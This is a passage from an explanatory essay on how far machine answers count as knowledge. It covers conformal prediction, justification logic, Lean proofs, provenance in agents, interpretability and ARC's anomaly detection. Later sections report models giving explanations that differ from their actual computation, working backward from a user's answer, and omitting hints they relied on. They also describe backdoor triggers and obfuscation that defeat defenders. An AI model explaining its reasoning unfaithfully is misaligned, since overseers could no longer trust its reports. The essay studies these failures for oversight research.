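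These guarantees don't depend on why a rule works. The controller that followed the lights would meet them, because the lights did predict the temperature in the building that supplied the examples. The formulas also don't identify which cases the rule gets wrong.

### One answer and many records

Suppose a controller's thermometer sits in a duct. With the fan on, air from the room flows past it, and with the fan off it doesn't. Over 900 hours the controller has this record:

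| Hours counted | Number | Right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| Fan on | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Fan off | 100 | 50 | 50% |

If the controller is right 95 per cent of the time when the fan is on, which is eight-ninths of cases, and 50 per cent of the time when it is off, it is right exactly 90 per cent of the time overall. When it concludes that the room is cool while the fan is off, the conclusion therefore comes both from a process that is right 90 per cent of the time and from one that is right half the time. Reliabilism doesn't yet determine whether the conclusion is justified.

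Philosophers call this the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate it with Smith, who sees a maple tree through her window. The process that produced her belief is an instance of seeing, of identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). These types of process differ greatly in reliability. Conee and Feldman demand a general rule for choosing the relevant type, one that gives plausible verdicts without implicitly judging how good the evidence is. They consider the prospects of finding such a rule "worse than bleak".

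Jack Lyons proposes that the relevant process is the complete procedure the mind follows, together with conditions that affect it in a lawlike way, such as lighting. An engineer could treat the fan as such a condition and use the 50 per cent figure. But humidity and the sensor's age may matter too, and adding enough conditions could narrow the population to a single hour, with a record of either 0 or 100 per cent. Erik Olsson relies instead on the descriptions people naturally choose. Most people, for example, say "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". This may work for descriptions like "she saw it", but people have no settled vocabulary for what a neural network does.

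Other philosophers reply that the problem isn't unique to reliabilism. In Goldman's example, Henry watches Geraldine make more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots and can tell that her technique is reliable even though he can't specify it. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who has two different records and must decide now whether to rely on an answer.

A manager who can see that the fan is off should prefer the record for hours when the fan was off. But narrower populations contain fewer cases. By the formula for a single classifier, 100 hours determine the controller's share of right answers to within 14 percentage points with 95 per cent probability, but ten hours only to within 43.

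### Calibrated confidence

If a system reports a confidence with each answer, a tester can also group its past answers by confidence and count how many in each group are right. The system is *calibrated* if its answers are right as often as the reported confidence indicates, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. If only 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 99 per cent confidence are right, the designer can make it report 80 per cent instead, which corrects the confidence without changing any answer.

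Calibration doesn't determine which record to use. If the controller in the duct reports 90 per cent confidence every hour, it is calibrated over the 900 hours. If it detects whether the fan is on and reports 95 or 50 per cent accordingly, it is also calibrated, and far more useful. Designers can require calibration within each of several groups, such as hours with the fan on and hours with it off, but they have to choose the groups.

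### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a record to give a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and it works with any model. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) sets out the most common version. To apply it to a controller, suppose someone measures the real temperature with an accurate instrument for 99 hours that played no part in training. The designer wants the set to contain the real temperature 90 per cent of the time:

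1. Choose a score for how badly a prediction fits the truth, such as the distance between the reading and the real temperature.
2. Calculate the score for each of the 99 held-out hours and sort the scores from low to high.
3. Take the score in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 1.6 degrees.
4. For a new reading of 20 °C, return every temperature within 1.6 degrees of it, from 18.4 to 21.6 °C.

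The method assumes that the new hour is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that all orders of the 100 hours are equally probable. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability that it is among the lowest 90 is exactly 90 per cent. In general, with *n* held-out cases and an allowed error rate of α, the coverage is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

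For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the model's confidence in the right label. If the cutoff is 0.7, the set contains every diagnosis with at least 30 per cent confidence. A clear X-ray might give only "Covid-19", while an unclear one might give "Covid-19 or influenza".

Exchangeability fails if someone collects the 99 hours in winter and uses the controller in summer, and the coverage can be anything. Even without such a change, 90 per cent is the average coverage over all possible sets of 99 hours. A single set gives coverage within about 3 percentage points of that average roughly two times in three.

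The coverage is also an average over cases, so it could be 95 per cent with the fan on and 50 per cent with it off. A designer might instead want 90 per cent coverage for each individual case, but without further assumptions, only nearly useless sets can provide it. Suppose the question is whether a patient has Covid-19, and nobody else's X-ray is exactly like hers. The held-out data would look the same whether the right answer for her X-ray is yes or no. A method that must work in both situations has to include "yes" at least 90 per cent of the time and "no" at least 90 per cent of the time, so it has to return both answers at least 80 per cent of the time. The designer can avoid this by assuming that similar X-rays usually have the same diagnosis, or by settling for coverage within a few broad groups, each with its own held-out cases.

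### Filtering a language model's claims

Since 2024, researchers have used conformal prediction to remove doubtful claims from the answers of language models. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) summarizes the original method, by Mohri and Hashimoto. With 99 held-out answers and a target of 90 per cent, it would work like this:

1. Split each answer into separate claims, check each claim against a reference, and give it a confidence score.
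2. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that would remove every false claim. If the most confident false claim scores 0.7, the cutoff is just above 0.7.
3. Sort the 99 cutoffs and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. Delete every claim that scores below 0.85 from new answers.

If new questions are exchangeable with the old ones, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that no false claim remains in an answer. This guarantee is much stronger than each claim having a 90 per cent chance of being true. Ten such claims with independent errors would all be true only about 35 per cent of the time.

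A filter that deleted every claim would also meet the target, so the quality of the result depends on how many claims the filter keeps, as *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains. Of five claims about Elizabeth I with scores of 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.60, the filter would keep three. A stronger model, or scores that better separate true claims from false ones, would let it keep more.

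*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that the standard approach uses a single cutoff for all questions. Answers about capital cities may then nearly always be right, while answers about obscure people are right far less than 90 per cent of the time. Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to give guarantees for different groups of questions. The guarantee also depends on how answers are checked against the reference. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a second model can make that check, and the 90 per cent then refers to how often that model judges the answers correct.

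Filtering claims one by one can leave a lucky conclusion in place. When the model calculated Jo's reading time, it wrote that she had read −30 pages but still reached the right answer, 4 hours. A perfect filter would delete the false step and keep the answer without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a later method that requires *coherent factuality*. It represents the claims as a graph of their dependencies and keeps a claim only together with those it depends on. If the graph shows that "4 hours" depends on the −30 pages, the method removes the answer too. The method assumes that the right dependencies are available, but in practice they may not be.

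### Learners that may decline to answer

A learner can also avoid errors by answering only when its data determine the answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives the example of an agent looking for the cheapest of three routes. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13. If it guesses the costs it hasn't observed, it estimates the other two routes at 14 and takes the middle route forever, although the top one costs only 12. If it calculates only the costs that its data determine, it treats the top route's cost as unknown, tries that route and finds that it is cheaper.

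In "knows what it knows" learning, an opponent may choose the cases. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know" and then receives the right answer. The probability that it ever gives an inaccurate answer must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must be limited. Unlike a PAC guarantee, this one doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones.

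With a finite list of rules and no noise, the learner keeps every rule that fits the data so far and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it asks, and the reply eliminates at least one rule. Li and his co-authors imagine a bar with ten regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, so the learner asks at most 89 times before it can always predict whether there will be a fight. Memorizing the outcome for every possible group could take 1,024 questions.

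A learner that followed the majority of the remaining rules would never abstain and would make at most six mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the rules. For some problems the difference is far greater. To learn which of *n* conditions must all hold, a learner that may guess needs to make at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but one that may not guess can have to answer "I don't know" a number of times that grows in proportion to 2^(*n*/2). *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners between these extremes, which may make some mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions.

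### A cutoff between 3 and 7

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, study learners that train on a fixed set of examples and then either certify an answer as correct or abstain. Suppose a sensor gives a signal from 0 to 10, and a room counts as hot when the signal reaches some unknown cutoff. In the training data, the room was cool at every signal up to 3 and hot at every signal from 7. No signals between 3 and 7 occurred, so the cutoff can be any number above 3 and up to 7:

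| New signal | If the cutoff is 4 | If the cutoff is 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cool | Cool | "Cool", certified |
| 5 | Hot | Cool | Abstain |
| 8 | Hot | Hot | "Hot", certified |

This is the possible-worlds definition of knowledge, with rules as the worlds. The learner's local state is its training data, and it can't rule out any rule that would have produced the same labels. The learner certifies an answer exactly when the answer is correct under all of those rules. Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner can certify more. At a signal of 5, for instance, a certificate for either answer would be wrong under some rule that fits the data.

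Certified answers stay correct under distribution shift. If the signals in another building were all between 0 and 2, or all between 8 and 10, every certificate would still be correct. If most signals there were near 5, the learner would abstain more often but make no errors. The certificates hold even if the two buildings have no signals in common, which would make ordinary comparisons of the two distributions useless.

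Certificates can also cover tampering. If the signal is 9 and someone may have shifted it by less than 2, the original was above 7, so the room is hot. This certificate guarantees both that the answer stays the same and that it is right, whereas a certified robustness radius guarantees only the first.

These guarantees assume that the true rule is among the candidates and that the labels are correct. If the sensor overflows in very hot rooms and its signal drops back to 1, no cutoff is the true rule, and the learner certifies a very hot room as cool.

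### The price in abstentions

How often the learner abstains in a new building depends on where the signals fall. Suppose that signals in the training building are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the true cutoff is 5. A rule that is wrong on at most a share *r* of them has a cutoff within 10*r* of 5. These nearly correct rules disagree in a band 20*r* wide, which contains a share 2*r* of the signals in the training building. In a building where all signals are spread evenly between 4 and 6, the band contains a share 10*r* of them, until *r* reaches 0.1 and the band covers them all.

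The *disagreement coefficient*, Θ, is the largest ratio of the band's share in the new building to *r*, over all *r* above ε. Here it is 2 for the training building and 10 for the other one. Balcan and colleagues proved that, on average over training samples:

> share of new cases with a certified answer ≥ 1 − Θε − δ

The required number of examples is proportional to (1/ε²)(*d* + ln(1/δ)), where *d*, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is, is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For cutoffs, *d* is 1. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the learner certifies at least 97 per cent of answers in the training building and at least 89 per cent in the other.

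A more flexible set of rules can contain more rules that fit the training data but disagree on new inputs. Suppose the lights and the thermometer both matched the real temperature in every training hour, and the candidate rules are "follow the lights" and "follow the thermometer". A reliable learner answers when the two agree and abstains when they don't, so it can't take the shortcut of following the lights when the thermometer disagrees. In a building where the lights are unrelated to the heat, it abstains half the time. A large neural network can represent far more rules, and for most new inputs some of the rules that fit the data will probably disagree. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to apply their method efficiently to neural networks.

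### Whether a guarantee excludes luck

Test accuracy, PAC bounds, calibration and conformal coverage all count a true answer as a success, however it came about. If the thermometer sticks at 20 °C in a room at 20 °C, the conformal set from 18.4 to 21.6 °C contains the real temperature, and the hour improves the coverage. These guarantees limit false answers directly but lucky ones only indirectly. Suppose that a conclusion from a stuck thermometer is right with probability *q*. For every false conclusion, a stuck thermometer then produces *q*/(1 − *q*) lucky ones on average. If at most 1 per cent of all answers are false, the limits are:

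| Probability that a stuck thermometer is right | Lucky answers per false one | Most answers that can be lucky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9% |
| 1 | Unlimited | 100% |

A low error rate therefore makes Gettier-like errors rare only where a broken instrument would often be wrong. It doesn't limit them in mild weather, when a broken instrument would usually be right anyway.

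A certified answer is right under every rule that fits the data. If the assumptions hold, it cannot be right merely by luck, so the certificate rules out a Gettier-like error in that single case. With noisy data, "knows what it knows" learning has a small chance of failure, so it makes such errors rare but does not rule them out.

When the assumptions fail, the learner can again be right by luck. Suppose the true cutoff is 4.8, and someone mistakenly labels a training hour with a signal of 5 as cool. The learner now places the cutoff above 5 and certifies a signal of 4.5 as cool. The answer is true, but the learner would have abstained without the false label. Like Smith, it reaches a true conclusion from a false premise. Balcan and colleagues propose certifying an answer only if all rules with few enough training errors agree on it. Suppose the correctly labeled examples are cool at 1, 2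 and 3, and hot at 7, 8 and 9. If the learner allows for one wrong label, the cutoff can be anywhere above 3 and up to 8, so the learner abstains at 4.5.

This remedy doesn't help with a sensor that gets stuck after training. The certificates rest on the assumption that the signal determines whether the room is hot. A stuck sensor breaks that connection, just as fake barns break the one between looking like a barn and being one. A certificate is therefore defeasible knowledge in Moses and Shoham's sense. If the sensor sticks at 2, the learner certifies every room as cool and is right about the cool ones by luck.

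## Checking what the answer was based on

Counting correct answers can't reveal that a sensor is stuck on a cool reading while the rooms are in fact cool, so someone has to check what the answers were based on. They can examine the reasons the system gives, how its information reached it, or the computation that produced the output.

### Giving each reason a name

The formula K φ records that an agent knows φ but not why. Justification logic adds the reason. It writes

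> t:φ

for "t is a reason for φ", where t might be a proof, a sensor reading or a witness's report. Reasons combine by an application rule:

> if s:(φ → ψ) and t:φ, then (s·t):ψ

The compound s·t records both s and t, so the logic can distinguish claims that possible-worlds models treat as equivalent. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (Artemov, 2017) gives the example of 0 = 0 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Both are true in every possible world, but a proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

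Artemov's models contain two sets of reasons. The agent relies on the *accepted* ones. The *knowledge-producing* ones are good enough for knowledge and must never support a false claim. The agent believes φ if it accepts some reason for φ. It knows φ if at least one reason for φ is both accepted and knowledge-producing.

He applies this to a case that Russell published in 1912. The late Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman. A man thinks it was Balfour, and concludes that the late Prime Minister's name began with B. There are two reasons for this true conclusion:

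| Reason | Accepted by the man? | Knowledge-producing? |
|---|---|---|
| It was Campbell-Bannerman | No | Yes |
| It was Balfour | Yes | No |

No reason has "yes" in both columns, so the man believes the conclusion but doesn't know it. A logic that recorded only whether each column contains a "yes" would wrongly classify his belief as knowledge, because he accepts one reason for the claim and a different reason could produce knowledge of it. Someone who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes is in the same position, because a sound reason for the answer exists but they didn't use it.

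### Finding the false premise

Artemov treats the Balfour reason as a single unit and stipulates that it does not produce knowledge. We can find the fault by splitting the reason up. Let b be the man's reason for "it was Balfour", and s his reason for "if it was Balfour, the name began with B". His reason for the conclusion is s·b. Because b supports a falsehood, it can't produce knowledge. But s·b supports only a true claim, so the ban on false conclusions does not exclude it. We also need a rule that a compound reason produces knowledge only if all its parts do. Artemov gets this effect by building the set of knowledge-producing reasons from sound starting points only.

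The controller's reason has parts too:

- c supports "if the thermometer works, then if it reads 20 °C, the room is at most 22 °C".
- m supports "the thermometer works".
- a supports "it reads 20 °C".

By two applications, (c·m)·a is a reason to conclude that the room is at most 22 °C. If the thermometer is stuck, m supports a falsehood and the compound reason fails, even if the room is in fact at most 22 °C. Tracking reasons this way improves on the logic for Byzantine systems, in which a controller that garbled one message last month counts as faulty in everything it believes today. The garbled message is not part of (c·m)·a, so it does not affect this belief.

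Tracking reasons in the same way also helps with the case of Henry and the red barn. His reason for believing "that is a red barn" is good, since nobody can paint the fakes red. Applying "every red barn is a barn" to it gives him a good reason for believing "that is a barn". His other reason for believing this, that the thing has the shape of a barn, is bad. He can know that it is a barn by relying on the good reason, so closure still holds.

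The controller can't use the logic to find out that m is false, since it has the same reasons in both cool rooms. An inspector can use the logic to find which premise to check, but only if someone wrote m down. Some lucky beliefs also don't depend on a false premise. In Skyrms's case, the man reasons that earlier matches lit and that if they did, this one will. If "if … then" is false only when the first part is true and the second false, both premises are true, because the radiation does light the match. A modeler would have to declare the reason bad on other grounds.

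Artemov says that his models do not analyze why some reasons produce knowledge. *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief* (2014) uses a similar logic to argue that Gettier's cases threaten only an internal notion of justification, not one that requires *adequate* reasons. But it warns that this account is circular if "adequate" just means "suitable for knowledge". Requiring every reason to be a proof would avoid the circularity, but only because there would be no inadequate reasons left to distinguish from adequate ones. *A Logic of Interactive Proofs (Formal Theory of Knowledge Transfer)* (2012) shows that if Smith's "strong evidence" in Gettier's job story is a proof, the story's assumptions contradict each other, because a proof that Jones will get the job rules out Smith getting it.

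### Knowledge in five strengths

In Gettier's second case, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, so he concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car is a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most philosophers deny that Smith knows his conclusion. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) keeps the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and accepts that Smith does know.

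On their account, belief and knowledge come in five strengths, from 1 (more likely than not) to 5 (certain). Smith's argument supports his conclusion only at level 1, so he knows it at level 1. They also require that the agent can express its justification and that others can survey it. By that standard, they deny that most of what people call machine learning is learning.

The grade is useful to anyone deciding how far to rely on Smith. But it is based on his argument, which would have been the same if Jones had owned the Ford, so Smith would also know at level 1 in that ordinary case. Likewise, the controller gets the same grade whether its thermometer is working or stuck. Reserving the word "knowledge" for level 5 would exclude the lucky cases, but also nearly everything else a machine can learn from a sensor. Tracking reasons at least distinguishes Smith's two situations, though only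 for someone who knows about the rental.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Explicit reasons work best in mathematics, because a computer can check them. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that can be checked this way. Its notation is close to Artemov's. A proof t of φ is an object written t : φ, and applying a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.

Suppose an engineer gives Lean three premises: a working thermometer is right to within 2 degrees, the thermometer reads 20 °C, and the thermometer works. Lean will accept a proof that the room is at most 22 °C. Without the last premise, it will accept only a proof of the weaker claim that if the thermometer works, the room is at most 22 °C. This weaker claim is what Moses and Shoham's controller knows for certain. An accepted proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but someone has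 to check the actual thermometer to find out whether it works.

Pure mathematics involves no measurements, but a formal statement can still differ from the intended one. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 60 − 90 is 0, so a theorem about subtraction may not mean what a reader expects. Anyone checking someone else's Lean file must also make sure that the file adds no axioms of its own and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof.

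### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The model had formalized every argument in Lean for an earlier set of ten results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results in the new manuscripts had a Lean formalization, and that OpenAI acknowledged some of the others might contain errors.

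Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. In Artemov's notation, the two dependent papers had reasons of the form s·t, where t stands for the faulty construction. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

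Infobae reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A reader who believed a true theorem because of a flawed but fixable proof would be right by luck.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The number of failures matters to anyone reading an unchecked proof. Suppose the model finds sound proofs for 300 of 4,000 problems and, for 1 in 50 of the other 3,700, writes a flawed proof that nobody catches. The release then contains 74 flawed results among 374, or about 20 per cent, although the model seldom produced a convincing mistake. Lean removes this worry for the theorems it has checked, because the number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether an accepted proof is correct.

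### A correct formal proof of a bad argument

Formalization answers a narrower question than many readers assume. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe how a model usually turns a written proof into a Lean proof:

1. The model has a correct formal statement of the theorem and a written proof.
2. It writes a formal proof, using the written one as a guide.
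3. Lean accepts or rejects the formal proof.
4. If Lean rejects it, the model revises it and tries again.

Nothing in this loop compares the accepted proof with the written one. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

Their simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product is −1, while the expression equals 1. The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Astra was supposed to write the given argument in Lean, but it returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. If a student handed in the faulty proof with this Lean file attached, the file would verify the theorem but not the student's argument.

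Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written paper and the Lean proof for OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so it assumes more smoothness and proves a weaker result. In another place, the paper and the Lean proof give different bounds and use different methods to prove them.

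They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right and the formal statement is correct, the Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to use the lemma in their own work.

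Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving an ambiguity may require solving a problem no computer can solve. Their argument concerns the worst case, so a mathematician can still compare one lemma with its translation. They did this themselves and found it slow and delicate.

### When software mistakes a guess for an observation

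Few of a machine's conclusions have formal proofs. A weaker check is to record provenance, or where each piece of information came from. This matters for agent software, which lets a language model call tools such as a database or a web search and adds the results to the model's input.

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) point out that a tool can itself be a language model. In their main example, an agent calls a tool named "risk expert", which passes the task to a second model and returns that model's opinion. The software files the opinion as a tool result, as it would a database record, and the agent treats it as a fact. In another example, a tool guesses with a confidence of 0.65 that a patient has pneumonia. The system records the guess as an observation and can then assert the diagnosis outright.

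Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering*: a weakly supported claim crosses a trusted boundary and is then treated as strongly supported, although nothing in between added an observation or a validated rule of inference. If the patient does have pneumonia, the system has a true belief with apparently good support, but that support has no connection to her lungs. They describe this as an architectural form of the Gettier problem. Unlike Gettier's stories, it needs no coincidence to set up, because the software upgrades every such guess.

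Their central theorem is that circular justification is inevitable under three assumptions: the software treats claims from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable, it accepts every tool result as an observation, and text from a language model can influence whether the system asserts a claim. The proof sketch follows a claim from the agent to the expert model and back to show that a claim of the same type has helped decide the original claim's status.

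This circularity is weaker than its name suggests. Two human witnesses also produce claims of the same type, and one can still support the other. Suppose each of two models is right about a yes-or-no question 65 per cent of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.65²/(0.65² + 0.35²), or about 78 per cent. If the second always repeats the first's mistakes, the probability stays at 65 per cent. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that using one model to judge another is structurally unsound without further safeguards, but the example suggests that a judge's value depends on how independent its errors are of the other model's, as it did for the two thermometers on one power supply. Their case against treating the judge's opinion as an *observation* is stronger.

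### Observation, computation and generation

Their remedy is to label each tool with one of three types:

| Type | What the tool does | May its output count as an observation? | For the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reports the state of the world | Yes | Thermometer |
| Computation | Transforms observations by fixed rules | Yes | Conversion from °F to °C |
| Generator | Produces new claims | No | Language model that estimates the temperature |

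A generator's output stays weak no matter how good the model is or which channel carries it. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that this separation systematically rules out the conditions necessary for Gettier situations.

The stuck thermometer shows that labelling every tool correctly doesn't rule out lucky success. The thermometer is an observer, and comparing 20 with 22 is a computation. Both labels are correct and no language model is involved, yet the controller is right only by luck when the room happens to be cool. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that an observer returns the actual state of the world. This excludes Russell's stopped clock by definition, because it would not count as an observer. But an engineer who labels the tools before installing them can't know which ones will stop working.

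The labels do exclude one route to a lucky belief, in which the software promotes a guess to an observation, but only if the labels follow the data. If an agent saves a model's guess in a database and looks it up later, the query is an observer, and the guess comes back as an observation. Sorting a list of guesses doesn't turn them into observations either, so a computation's output must take the weakest label among its inputs. Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code more crudely marks everything except a confirmed observer's output as weak, which contradicts their statement that computations can serve as observations.

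The generator label can also understate how well supported a claim is. A network that reads X-rays is a generator, but it may have a long record of being right about similar patients, which a reliabilist would count as support. A language model's proof starts as a generator's output and becomes well supported once Lean accepts it, because Lean's rules are validated. The paper does not measure how often real agents launder guesses or how much the labels would help.

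### Reading a state and changing it

Provenance traces information only as far as the model. To find out what the model did with that information, researchers examine its internal states. A probe shows only that a state carries information about a fact. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the state and see what effect that has.

Take the controller that learned to follow the lights. Suppose its network stores the thermometer's verdict in one internal number and the state of the lights in another, and only the second affects its answer. A probe on the first number says correctly whether the room is hot in 90 per cent of hours, which might reassure an engineer. An intervention gives a different result:

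| Test | Number for the thermometer | Number for the lights |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: does it predict whether the room is hot? | Yes, in 90% of hours | Yes, in 95% of hours |
| Intervention: does changing it change the answer? | No | Yes |

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) checked what Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, based an answer on. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers found internal features that seemed to represent Texas and replaced them with features for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model was using the state as an intermediate step.

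An intervention can mislead by putting the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, where the result is weak evidence about normal behavior. Finding no effect is also inconclusive, because another part of the network may take over the function of the part that a researcher disabled.

### When the stated method is not the method used

The same study compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with the explanation it gives. One path inside the model estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

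The model reached 95 by a method that works, so the answer wasn't lucky, but that method wasn't the one it presented. An auditor who approved the answer because carrying the 1 is valid would have checked a computation that never took place. This mismatch is the reverse of Russell's case, in which the man used a bad reason although a good one existed.

In another, more troubling example from the study, the researchers gave the model a problem with a cosine it could not calculate, along with an answer the user claimed to have found by hand. The model worked backward from that answer to choose a value for the intermediate step, then presented the steps in forward order. If the user's answer had been right, a reader would have seen a true conclusion and an apparently independent derivation of it, even though the model had based the derivation on the user's answer.

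Such omissions are common when models use hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of them on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are from early 2025, and newer ones may differ. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the researcher has to know which hint to plant.

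Tracing internal steps doesn't require such a guess, but the method is limited. Lindsey and colleagues worked with a simplified replacement for the model and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Noticing an abnormal reason

Noticing that something has changed may not require understanding every step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group founded by Paul Christiano, proposed a method for this called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It grew out of an imaginary case in the group's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and people check on the diamond through a camera. Normally the screen shows a diamond because there is one in the vault. But if someone stole it and put a photograph in front of the camera, the screen would look the same.

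Suppose the system includes a model that predicts what the camera will show. Christiano's 2022 essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests roughly this procedure:

1. Collect cases in which people are confident that the diamond was really there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal workings, of why it predicted a diamond on the screen in those cases.
3. In a new case where the model predicts a diamond on the screen, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
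4. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

The procedure doesn't require anyone to identify the part of the model that represents the diamond. It can also raise the alarm while the diamond is still in the vault. A thief might install the photograph and then fail to open the vault, so the people watching would be right that the diamond is safe, but only by luck. An accuracy check would pass this case, but the procedure should flag it because the prediction is based on the photograph.

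The explanation in step 2 can't be a full proof, because proofs about large networks are infeasible. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed *heuristic arguments*, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose two cameras each show a diamond half the time. If they were independent, they would agree half the time. If they always agree, the explanation is missing a connection, which is that both cameras are pointed at the same diamond. When a hacker makes both screens show a diamond, they agree for a reason that this explanation doesn't include.

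The method detects departures from the normal reason, so it works only if the normal reason is good. For the X-ray networks, the normal reason during training included the letters on the image. A detector trained on those cases could accept a diagnosis based on the letters and flag one based on the lungs. The method also requires the abnormal case to produce a difference inside the model. The controller with the stuck thermometer processes a reading of 20 as it always does, so there is no internal difference to detect.

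### How far anomaly detection has got

ARC's clearest theoretical results concern a simplified version of the problem. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a game:

- An attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen input, the trigger. The attacker changes the function's output on the trigger and leaves it the same almost everywhere else.
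- A defender receives the changed function and one input, and must say whether that input is the trigger.

With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can win depends essentially on how flexible the set of possible functions is, using the same measure that determines how many examples a learner needs. With realistic computing power, the defender can win whenever the functions are efficiently learnable, and sometimes when they are not. But under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defender can win for all programs of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble a program so that an efficient defender cannot spot its special case. There is therefore probably no efficient method that works on every possible network. Ordinary training does not deliberately scramble a network, however, so a method that works on trained networks may still be possible.

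Experiments have used simpler detectors, which flag internal activity that is statistically unusual compared with trusted cases. Researchers test them on "quirky" models, trained to answer correctly when the question mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) reports that such a detector distinguished the two kinds of answer with an AUC of 0.94. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) covers many detectors and a wider range of cases. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. These tests are also easier than the task ARC's detector would face, because the name Bob is itself unusual in the trusted data. Internal activity can also be unusual without the model having produced its answer for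 an abnormal reason.

### The three checks side by side

The methods need different access and miss different cases:

| | Explicit reasons | Provenance | Internal causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs access to | The argument, divided into premises and steps | The source of every input, with labels that survive storage | The model's internal states and, for anomaly detection, a set of trusted cases |
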